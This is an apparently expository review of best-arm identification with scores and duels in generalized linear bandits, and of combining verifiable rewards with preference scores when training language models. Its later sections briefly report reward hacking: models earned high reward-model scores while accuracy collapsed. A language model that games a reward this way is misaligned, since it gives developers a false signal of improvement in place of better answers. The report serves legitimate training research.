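*Best Arm Identification in Generalized Linear Bandits via Hybrid Feedback*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, studies how to find the best arm with few queries when the learner can ask for a score or a duel at any time. A score of arm x depends on x·θ, and a duel between x and y depends on (x − y)·θ. Both signals follow generalized linear models, a family that includes normal noise and yes-or-no answers. The two signals may have different link functions, but the learner must know both.

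Suppose that all answers are yes or no with a logistic link, that θ is (1, 1), and that two arms have the features x = (0.6, 0.5) and y = (0.6, 0.1). A score of x is positive with probability σ(1.1) = 0.75, and x wins a duel against y with probability σ(0.4) = 0.60. A single answer with probability p provides information p(1 − p) times the product of the feature vector with itself. For n scores of x and m duels, the total is

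$$n\begin{pmatrix}0.068&0.056\\0.056&0.047\end{pmatrix}+m\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.038\end{pmatrix}$$

The scores determine only the sum 0.6θ₁ + 0.5θ₂, and the duels determine only θ₂, because the two arms have the same first feature. Substituting θ₂ from the duels into the sum gives θ₁.

As in the lower bound of Wang and colleagues, evidence from scores and duels adds up. Zeng and colleagues estimate θ by minimising the sum of both negative log-likelihoods, $\mathcal L(\theta)$. They then need a region that contains the true weights at every step, even though the learner chooses queries in the light of earlier answers. The argument goes as follows:

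1. For any candidate θ, divide the likelihood of all answers so far under θ by their likelihood under the true weights. Before the first answer, this ratio is 1.
2. Whichever query comes next, the expected ratio after the answer equals the ratio before it. This holds for scores and duels alike, so switching between them does no harm.
3. The average ratio over all candidates has the same property. It is never negative and starts at 1, so the probability that it ever exceeds 1/δ is at most δ.
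4. If the true weights fitted the data much worse than the best estimate, the candidates near that estimate would fit much better than the true weights too, and the average ratio would be large. With probability at least 1 − δ, this never happens.

The loss at the true weights therefore exceeds the smallest loss by at most

$$c_t=\log\frac1\delta+d\,\log\max\left\{e,\ \frac{2eSG_t}{d}\right\}$$

where d is the number of features, S a known limit on the length of θ, and G_t a limit on the steepness of the loss, which grows in proportion to the number of queries. The next step turns this into an ellipsoid around the estimate $\hat\theta$:

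$$(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top A_t\,(\theta-\hat\theta)\le c_t$$

The matrix A_t is the sum of the discounted information from all answers. For logistic answers, the learner divides the information from a score by 2(1 + S) and the information from a duel by 2(1 + 2S). These discounts are safety factors for the curvature of the loss. The discount is larger for duels because the difference between two feature vectors can be twice as long as either vector. With S = 5, a score counts for about a sixth, and a duel for an eleventh, of what it would be worth if the estimate were already accurate. The algorithm therefore gives scores slightly more weight relative to duels than the statistics alone would justify.

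### Choosing the next query and stopping

The algorithm, HyTS-GLB, adapts a method called Track-and-Stop, which calculates the ideal share of each query and then tries to match these shares:

1. It starts with d queries whose feature vectors point in independent directions.
2. It estimates θ from all answers so far and finds the arm that currently looks best.
3. It stops if this arm is better than every other arm for all weights in the ellipsoid.
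4. Otherwise, it calculates the shares of scores and duels that would make its least certain comparison between the leader and a rival as precise as possible.
5. It usually asks the query that is furthest below its target share so far, and occasionally a random query from a fixed set. The probability of a random query falls over time. It then returns to step 2.

The variance of the estimated difference between arm 1 and rival i is proportional to (x₁ − x_i)ᵀA⁻¹(x₁ − x_i). Write A(w) for the information per query when the shares are w, and Δ_min for the smallest gap in utility between the best arm and a rival. The difficulty of a problem is then

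$$T^*=\min_w\ \max_{i\neq1}\ \frac{(x_1-x_i)^\top A(w)^{-1}(x_1-x_i)}{\Delta_{\min}^2}$$

Zeng and colleagues prove that the learner needs at most about 4T\* log(1/δ) queries as δ approaches zero.

This limit leaves out the second part of c_t, which can be much larger than the first at ordinary confidence levels. With δ = 0.05, log(1/δ) is about 3, while after 1,000 scores with S = 5, the second part is about 20 for two features and 101 for twelve. The theorem is therefore a better guide to which mix of queries is efficient than to how many queries a real search will take.

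The design also measures every comparison precisely enough for the smallest gap, although a rival with a large gap needs much less precision. For scores and duels with equal normal noise, the paper shows that T\* is at most (Δ_max/Δ_min)² times the best possible value. This factor is 64 when the smallest gap is 0.05 and the largest is 0.40. If all rivals are equally far behind, T\* equals the best possible value.

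### When almost every score is positive

Yes-or-no answers provide little information when they are nearly certain, and one of the appendix examples shows how much this can matter. There are three arms, and θ is (S, 0):

| Arm | Features | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 0) | S/2 |
| 2 | (0.5 − 1/S, 0.5) | S/2 − 1 |
| 3 | (0.5 − 1/S, −0.5) | S/2 − 1 |

The best arm leads by one unit, whatever S is. It wins 73% of its duels, so these duels are always informative. But scores run into a ceiling. For S = 10, arm 1 gets a positive score 99.3% of the time and the others 98.2%. For S = 20, the figures are 99.995% and 99.988%. Zeng and colleagues show that T\* grows roughly as $S e^{S/2}$ with scores alone, but only in proportion to S with duels alone. Calculating the best shares for two values of S gives:

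| S | T\* with scores alone | T\* with duels alone | T\* with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,320 | 383 | 230 |
| 20 | 345,000 | 749 | 749 |

For S = 10, a learner with both signals needs 40% fewer queries than one with duels alone, even though scores are by far the worse signal on their own. The best plan uses 59% of the queries for scores of arms 2 and 3 and 41% for duels between them, and never queries arm 1. The duels determine the weight of the second feature, in which the two arms differ most, and the scores determine the weight of the first. From these weights, the learner can calculate that arm 1 is the best. An elimination algorithm without features can't do this, because it needs results from an arm to evaluate it. For S = 20, scores are so uninformative that the best plan uses only duels.

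In the other appendix example, the best arm has utility S/2 and each rival has utility −S/2. Scores are then the better signal, because a duel between the best arm and a rival depends on the full difference S, which makes its result even more predictable.

### When queries have different prices

In the version with costs, every query has a known price. The learner calculates the best design per unit of money instead of per query and leaves the rest of the algorithm unchanged. As δ approaches zero, the total cost is at most about 4 log(1/δ) times the corresponding difficulty.

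In the example with S = 10, suppose a score costs 1.5 and a duel 0.5. Again leaving out the factor of four, the plan above would cost 251 per unit of log(1/δ), while duels alone would cost 192. The best plan includes scores only if a score costs less than about 2.2 times as much as a duel. The cost at which a signal stops being worth using therefore depends on the arms as well as the noise.

### Simulations with 2 to 12 features

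In the main simulation, Zeng and colleagues use 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12 features and always one more arm than features. They set δ to 0.05 and average over 30 runs. The best arm has a utility of 3.6, and the others are evenly spaced below it, down to zero. For every number of features, HyTS-GLB needed fewer queries than its scores-only version, its duels-only version and RAGE-GLM, an earlier elimination method. GLGapE, another earlier method, didn't finish within the simulation budget.

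They also varied the prices in a problem with three arms and two features, setting the price of a score between one third and three times that of a duel. Whenever the prices differed, the cost-aware version had a lower total cost than the standard one because it moved queries to the cheaper signal.

The second signal doesn't always help. In a harder problem, each basic arm has a single feature, and one further arm is almost identical to the best. The best arm beats it in only 50.5% of duels, and the duels-only version needed more than 20 million queries. Scores of a different basic arm reveal the weight on which the difference mainly depends, with ten times the leverage. HyTS-GLB needed about as many queries as the scores-only version, and fewer than a random mix of scores and duels. It beat RAGE-GLM in only three of the seven dimensions tested.

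All these experiments generated scores and duels from the same θ with the link functions that the algorithm assumed, so they can't show how well the method would work with real judges.

### Scores for items, comparisons between categories

The two signals can be about different things. Zou, Zeng and Zuo (2026), in *Conversational Generalized Linear Bandits with Hybrid Feedback*, consider a recommender that gets a score for every film it suggests and sometimes asks whether the user prefers comedies or horror films. A category's features are a weighted average of the features of its films, so both signals depend on the same θ. Only the recommendations count towards regret. The algorithm, HyConUCB, recommends the item whose estimate plus uncertainty bonus is highest. It chooses comparisons that are informative and that together cover all directions in which categories differ.

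With T steps and ρ comparisons per step, the main term of the regret is of order

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{T}{\kappa_\star\,(1+\eta/\bar v)}}$$

where κ⋆ measures how predictable the scores of the best items are, $\bar v$ is the largest amount of variation in any item's score, and η measures the information from comparisons. Without comparisons, η is zero. The formula applies if the categories differ in every direction of the feature space. Otherwise, comparisons reduce only the part of the regret that comes from the directions they cover.

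The guaranteed improvement is small. For logistic answers, η is at most ρ/4, and $\bar v$ is 1/4 if some item is liked half of the time. One comparison for every five recommendations then lowers the bound by at most 9%. In simulations with the same comparison frequency, ten features, 5,000 items and 5,000 steps, regret was more than 40% lower than with scores alone. Some of this reduction is due to the 1,000 extra answers, since the scores-only method received no additional data in their place.

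Asking for comparisons mattered more than choosing them carefully. A variant that picked categories at random did slightly better than HyConUCB in one of the three main simulations. It also came first in a test that assigns questions to one of four language models, using real scores but simulated comparisons. A second variant asked for scores of single categories instead of comparisons. It performed about as well as HyConUCB at first, but fell behind when Zou and colleagues gave all items a high common level of appeal. At the highest level, its regret was almost the same as with no category questions. This is the ceiling effect again, which comparisons avoid because the common level cancels out.

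### When scores and duels reflect different preferences

Pooling can fail without warning when the two signals disagree. Suppose two answers differ only in length, and graders give length a weight of 0.2 while judges in duels give it −0.2. If three quarters of the information comes from duels, the pooled estimate is about −0.1. More queries shrink the confidence region around this value until it excludes both true weights. The learner then declares the shorter answer best, with a stated error probability of 5%, although the longer one has the higher mean score. If both signals provide equal information, the estimate stays near zero and the learner may never stop.

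Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees may fail in such cases. The method by Wang and colleagues needs the two signals to agree only on the order of the arms, whereas pooling also requires the sizes of the differences to match. The opening example already fails this test. If its grades are the chances of a yes under a logistic link, they imply these duel probabilities:

| Duel | Implied by the grades | Actual |
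|---|---|---|
| 1 against 2 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| 2 against 3 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 1 against 3 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

A different link function might fix this, but the learner would have to know it in advance. A practical precaution is to estimate θ from each signal separately and pool the two only if the estimates agree within their margins of error. The penalty that Agnihotri and colleagues use is a compromise between full pooling (very large λ) and ignoring the stored duels (λ = 0).

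### The cost of trusting every source

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, calculate how much disagreement increases regret when M sources compare the same pairs. All the sources give comparisons, so the results don't directly cover a mix of comparisons and scores. In each of T episodes, the learner tries a policy, and every source compares the outcome with that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal source would prefer the new outcome with some probability p. A real source may deviate from p in any episode, but its deviations total at most ω over all episodes.

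The best possible regret is of order √(T/M) + ω, up to logarithms. More sources reduce the first term, because their random errors average out, but they can't reduce the second if they are all biased in the same direction. A source that is off by 0.05 in every episode has an ω of 0.05T, so no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T.

A learner that treats all sources as ideal can do much worse. It averages the answers and uses a confidence region that allows only for chance errors. The region can then exclude the truth, and the learner keeps choosing a policy that only looks good because of the bias. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which its regret is at least of order ω√T, up to the maximum of T. For 10,000 episodes and four sources, leaving out constants and logarithms:

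| ω | Average deviation per episode | Best possible regret | Regret when ignoring deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 51 | 100 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 150 | 10,000 |

Their algorithm avoids the extra factor by giving less weight to answers about outcomes it has little data on, where a biased answer does the most damage because few other answers contradict it. The algorithm also uses these weights when it learns how the environment responds to actions, because biased preferences affect which policies it tries and therefore which data it collects.

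### Updating less often

HyTS-GLB recalculates its estimate and design after every answer, which takes a lot of computing time because the number of possible duels grows with the square of the number of arms. Zeng and colleagues suggest updating less often, but they leave open how this would affect the number of queries.

Part of the guarantee would clearly still hold if the learner asked its queries in rounds and checked the stopping rule only between them. The confidence region is valid at every step, whatever rule selects the queries, so the probability of choosing a wrong arm would still be at most δ. As with growing batches of numeric rewards, doubling the total number of queries in every round at most doubles the number needed. A learner that starts with 100 queries would reach about 100,000 after ten more rounds.

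The harm from a poor early design is harder to limit, because the best mix of scores and duels depends on which answers are nearly certain, and this is unknown before the learner has data. In the example with the ceiling, suppose a learner plans a single round as if both answers to every query were equally likely, and its guess of the best arm is correct. Its design needs 15% more queries than the ideal one when S = 10, but 28 times as many when S = 20, because it relies on scores to estimate the first weight and almost all of them are positive. A short first round could reveal such a ceiling, and the learner could then use mostly duels in the second.

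## Training language models on rewards and preferences together, 2022 to 2026

Developers often train language models with verifiable rewards, which are scores from a program that checks whether a mathematical result is right or whether code passes its tests. They usually use pairwise comparisons to train a reward model, which then scores the language model's answers. The language model therefore receives both signals as numbers, but only correctness has a fixed scale. A reward model's score, like any utility learned from pairwise comparisons, has no natural zero or unit.

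Developers can combine numeric rewards and preferences by fitting a reward model to both ratings and comparisons. They can also add a preference score to a verifiable reward during reinforcement learning, or train on one kind of signal after the other.

### One reward model from ratings and comparisons

The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues (2022) and Bai and colleagues (2022) used learn from comparisons, while others learn to predict the ratings people give to single answers. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia collected both ratings and comparisons for the same answers. Annotators first rated two answers to a prompt on five-point scales, including one for helpfulness. They then said which answer was slightly better, better or much better, and could not declare a tie.

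The preferences and the differences in helpfulness ratings agree closely, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

A model learns from ratings by minimising the squared difference between its reward and the rating. For comparisons, Wang and colleagues tested three losses. Write d for the reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one, and m for the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3:

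| Loss | Formula | Value if d = 2 and m = 1 | Value if d = 2 and m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | $-\log\sigma(d)$ | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(d-m)$ | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(d)$ | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The ordinary loss does not use the strength of the preference. The margin loss pushes the two rewards apart by at least about m, while the scaled loss has the same effect as repeating the pair m times in the data.

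To combine the signals, the researchers could have added the loss for ratings to a loss for comparisons, much as HyTS-GLB adds its two likelihoods. Instead, they fitted the model to helpfulness ratings first and then continued with comparisons. The table shows how well the models did on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers:

| Loss for comparisons | Comparisons only | Ratings first, then comparisons |
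|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

A model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0, so combining ratings with preferences beat ratings alone only when the scaled loss was used. The prompts, answers and starting model were the same throughout, but the gain was small. If all tasks counted equally, the 0.7-point gain would be about 20 tasks. The annotators compared the answers right after rating them, so the comparisons may partly repeat the ratings.

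The combined model's rewards no longer stay within the rating scale, because its last stage of training used only comparisons. A model trained on ratings mostly predicts values between 0 and 4. The final version, which scored 94.1 after some further tuning, produced rewards from −33.5 to 2.65.

### Adding preference scores to correctness

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) describes training on verifiable rewards as ordinary RLHF with a checking function in place of the reward model. The simplest way to use both is to add them:

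$$R(x,y)=v(x,y)+w\,r(x,y)$$

Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r is the reward model's score, and w is its weight.

Many developers then train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the language model writes a group of answers. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the answer's "advantage", and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

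Suppose a language model writes four answers to one question, and two of them are right:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Preference score | 3 | −1 | 4 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Sum with preference weighted by 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Plain sum, then normalised | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each signal normalised, then added | 1.73 | −0.21 | 0.21 | −1.73 |

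In the plain sum, wrong answer 3 ties for first place and right answer 2 ties for last. A weight of 0.1 puts both right answers ahead, as would any weight below 0.2 here, because the best-liked wrong answer scores five points more than the least-liked right one. Other questions may produce larger differences. With scores as widely spread as those of Nvidia's reward model, only a weight below about 0.028 would always put right answers ahead.

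A small weight also doesn't limit the influence of preferences when all four answers are right. GRPO then subtracts the correctness the answers share and divides by the spread of the weighted preference scores, so the weight cancels out. The advantages depend only on preferences and are the same whether w is 1 or 0.001. The same happens when all four answers are wrong, and the language model then learns to write the kind of wrong answer that the reward model scores highest.

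### What normalising fixes

Normalising the sum doesn't change the order of the answers, so answer 3 stays tied for first. Normalising also discards information, as Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) show in *GDPO*. If there are two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, and one answer earns neither reward, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one or both. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves more generally that any two combinations of rewards with the same weighted sum give the same training signal if the other answers stay the same.

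GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding them. In the example, answer 1 now ranks first on its own, because the larger spread of the preference scores no longer dominates the total. But answer 3 still ranks above answer 2. Normalising puts the signals in the same units, but it does not set how much more correctness should count.

The developer can now choose a weight without knowing the reward model's scale. In a group of G answers, two normalised preference scores differ by at most √(2G), while right and wrong answers differ by at least 2 in normalised correctness. Any weight below √(2/G) therefore keeps every right answer ahead of every wrong one. This limit is about 0.71 for four answers and 0.35 for 16.

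However, normalising can turn trivial differences into strong signals. Preference scores of 0.03, −0.01, 0.04 and 0 would give the same advantages as the scores in the table, even if differences that small were due to chance.

The scale problem also appears in measurements. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that when two rewards were added before normalising, one influenced the updates about ten times as strongly as the other, though neither was a preference score. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) is closer to the example because it trains an image generator on a Bradley-Terry preference score and a yes-or-no checklist of whether the image matches the prompt. Training on either reward alone lowered the other score. Training on both, with each normalised separately, raised the checklist score by 10.5% and the preference score by 3.5%.

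Liu and colleagues compared the two orders of normalising on a tool-calling task that rewarded correct calls and correct format. With a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters and five runs per method, normalising the rewards separately raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%.

### Letting correctness come first

A developer can also give correctness strict priority with a gate, so that the preference score counts only if the answer is right. In the example, the rewards become 4, 0, 0 and 0. Answer 2 still ties with the wrong answers, because its preference score of −1 cancels its reward for correctness. A gate therefore needs preference scores that are never negative.

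Liu and colleagues tested a gate with a different second reward, for answers of at most 4,000 tokens (word pieces). They trained a DeepSeek-R1 model with seven billion parameters on mathematics problems. Halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit. The gate, which rewards short answers only if they are right, had a much larger effect. These are the results on AIME, a mathematics competition:

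| Training | Accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum, then normalise | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Sum, then normalise, with gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Normalise separately | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Normalise separately, with gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last method made the model more accurate than it was before training. Liu and colleagues explain that models tend to maximise the easier reward first, whatever its weight. The experiment didn't include a preference score, but one may cause the same problem if the model can raise it more easily with polished wording than with correct reasoning.

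A gate ignores preferences between answers that the checking program marks wrong, which can discard useful information if the program makes mistakes. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) examined 750 answers to problems that are hard to check. The best rule-based checker accepted 68% of the right answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 92% of the right answers but also 46% of the wrong ones.

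Their method, HERO, uses preference scores for all answers but limits them to a narrow range within each class. Let s be an answer's position between the lowest preference score in its class (s = 0) and the highest (s = 1). The reward is

$$\hat r=\begin{cases}1-\beta+2\beta s & \text{if the checker accepts the answer}\\ -\alpha+2\alpha s & \text{if it rejects the answer}\end{cases}$$

With α = β = 0.1, the four answers get 1.1, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.1. As long as α and β add up to less than 1, no rejected answer can get a higher total than an accepted one, however high its preference score.

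Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on sets of 2,000 mathematics problems and compared HERO with the checker alone and the reward model alone. In each cell, the first figure is the average score on four tests that are easy to check, and the second is the average on two that are hard to check:

| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
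| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Half of each | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

They also tried plain weighted sums, which scored between 60.2 and 61.4 with three different weights on one of the hard tests, a set of 250 problems. The checker alone scored 61.0 and HERO 73.2, so adding the second signal was useful only with the limited ranges. On a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, HERO still had the highest averages, but usually by only two to four points. After training on easy problems, HERO scored 28.4 on the 250-problem test, below the checker's 31.6, though this difference could be chance.

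Much of HERO's gain came from answers that a gate would ignore. Using preference scores only among rejected answers raised results from 59.4 to 61.4 on easy tests and from 62.2 to 68.4 on a hard one. Some of the rejected answers were probably right, and others may have contained mostly good reasoning.

HERO also gives more weight during training to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. This raised the result on the hard test from 69.4 to 73.2. The published formula multiplies all rewards for a problem by the same number, which would cancel out when GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the code presumably applies the weight after that step.

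The reward model in these experiments was trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, so its scores mainly estimate whether an answer is right. The results show how to combine a strict measure of correctness with a lenient one, but not how well the method works when preferences reflect something else, such as tone or clarity.

### Training on one signal after the other

Training on preferences and numeric rewards in separate stages avoids having to add the two signals together. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe, trains on preferences first, then uses reinforcement learning with a fixed reward α for a verifiably correct answer and 0 for any other. It reports better results in areas such as mathematics while maintaining performance on other tasks.

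*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) uses the opposite order. Its first stage of reinforcement learning uses rule-based rewards. The second lasts 1,700 steps and adds preference-based rewards only in the last 400. The developers found that longer training on these rewards may lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without giving better answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that adding preference rewards is feasible only after the earlier stages have made the model's reasoning solid. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alibaba used the same approach for its larger Qwen 3 models, and Xiaomi used it for MiMo 7B.

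Tao and colleagues' experiments support the concern about reward hacking. When they trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average reward rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps. Accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% by step 100. The scores for the reward model in the table above presumably come from before this collapse.

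DeepSeek's formula for the second stage adds a rule-based reward for reasoning, a reward-model score for general questions, and rewards for format and language, which resembles the plain sum in the example. According to the text, however, the rules apply to reasoning data and the reward model to general data, so most answers seem to get only one of these two rewards. If so, normalising within groups largely solves the scale problem, because all answers in a group have the same kind of reward.

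The company had already divided the work this way in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), using rules wherever a program can check the answer and a learned reward model for tasks such as creative writing. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible. A program gives the same score every time and takes almost no compute, while a reward model is an approximation whose weaknesses a language model can exploit.

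The reports on Tulu 3 and DeepSeek-R1 are developers' accounts of their own training recipes, whereas the results on reward models, normalisation, gates and HERO come from controlled comparisons. The two recipes differ in their models, data and algorithms as well as in the order in which they use rewards and preferences, so their success doesn't show which order is better.

### What comparisons leave out

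Each of these methods takes the size of a preference from a reward model, which usually infers it from how often people choose one answer over another. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that this frequency is the wrong measure. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling mistake, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the Bradley-Terry model gives both preferences about the same importance. Most datasets contain only one comparison per pair, so developers can't even measure how often people would make each choice.

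They prove that no algorithm can always find the best language model from comparisons alone. The proof goes as follows:

1. Take two language models that differ on only two prompts. Model A gives the better answer to the first, and model B gives the better answer to the second.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on which answer is better for each prompt. One cares more about the first prompt and so prefers model A, while the other cares more about the second and prefers model B.
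3. Both developers give the same result for every comparison, so their datasets are identical.
4. An algorithm that sees only the dataset must choose the same model for both developers, and this is the wrong model for one of them.

Training involves such trade-offs. In one DPO run that Whitfill and Slocum examined, the loss fell overall but ended higher than it started for 27% of the prompts they tracked.

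More comparisons don't help, even if they are free of errors. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, show this for a model that has learned several strategies and must decide which one to use, but can't always tell questions apart. Suppose it must use the same strategy for three questions:

| Strategy | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
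| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Strategy C scores 0.9 on every question, which makes it the best overall, although it is never the best on any single question. If it scored 0.1 each time instead, every comparison would have the same result, but C would be the worst overall. Standard RLHF picks A in both cases because it ranks strategies by their Borda scores.

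Zhao and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm choosing among S strategies, there are utilities for which the best available model is better than the algorithm's result by a factor of at least order √S. For 100 strategies, this is a factor of ten, ignoring constants. They also prove a version for noisy judges who follow a form of the Bradley-Terry model, so the noise in people's choices doesn't always supply the missing information.

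They think the problem particularly affects reasoning. A model that often checks and corrects its own steps may rarely give the most elegant answer to a question, but it answers more questions correctly. Judges who see one question at a time may prefer a direct answer whenever the checking proves unnecessary. Developers could tell judges not to do this, but only if the developers already know that checking is useful. Verifiable rewards avoid this difficulty because they put all questions on one scale, though they give every correct answer the same score.

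### Asking how much better an answer is

Whitfill and Slocum measured the size of preferences directly by asking five annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one answer with another. The annotators made over 25,000 judgments on pairs of answers from two public collections of conversations. The researchers divided each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts to put everyone on a similar scale.

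Their method, CDPO, fits the same difference in implied rewards as DPO, but to a number instead of a choice. For a stated amount w to move from answer y to answer y′, it minimises

$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-w\right)^2$$

In the first experiment, the annotators also chose between whole models that differed on only three prompts. CDPO favoured the model they preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, CDPO was right 91.7% of the time and DPO 33.3%, counting ties as right for both.

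In a second experiment, which used an existing reward model in place of people, CDPO's average reward was 50% higher than DPO's. But CDPO received the exact differences in reward, so the result doesn't show how well it works with noisy human feedback.

In the third experiment, Whitfill and Slocum trained a language model with seven billion parameters on the human judgments. On new pairs, both methods picked the preferred answer about equally often (51.6% for CDPO and 51.1% for DPO). When each pair was weighted by the stated amount, CDPO scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style. On the chat benchmark Arena-Hard, CDPO won 5.9% of comparisons with GPT-4 and DPO won 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum describe this as almost 55% more wins, but the difference is only 2.1 percentage points.

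The main objection to numerical ratings is that they are noisy and that people use scales differently. Crowd experiments by Shah and colleagues gave this some support, since comparisons were usually more accurate than ratings. Annotators also disagree about how strong a preference is. In Nvidia's data, agreement on direction and strength combined was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It rose to 0.88 after the researchers removed outlying judgments and disputed pairs, but removing these is bound to increase agreement.

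Whitfill and Slocum reply that their annotators still compare two answers, that money is a familiar scale, and that stating an amount took only about 6% to 10% longer. They also report that CDPO predicted the amounts for new pairs with a squared error 56% lower than DPO's. Part of this difference may come from units, since DPO is not trained on the amounts and its rewards need not be on the same scale.

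Nvidia's results are separate evidence for recording how strong each preference is. When its reward models learned only from comparisons, training with the scaled loss, which gives more weight to stronger preferences, raised the score by 1.2 points over the ordinary loss. The margin loss used the same information but did not improve the score.

Random errors in ratings average out with enough data, but no number of comparisons can show which prompts matter more. Differences between raters are harder to correct. Dividing each rater's ratings by their standard deviation assumes that all raters see equally large differences between answers. If one rater thinks most differences are trivial and another often notices dangerous mistakes, this adjustment hides the difference between them.
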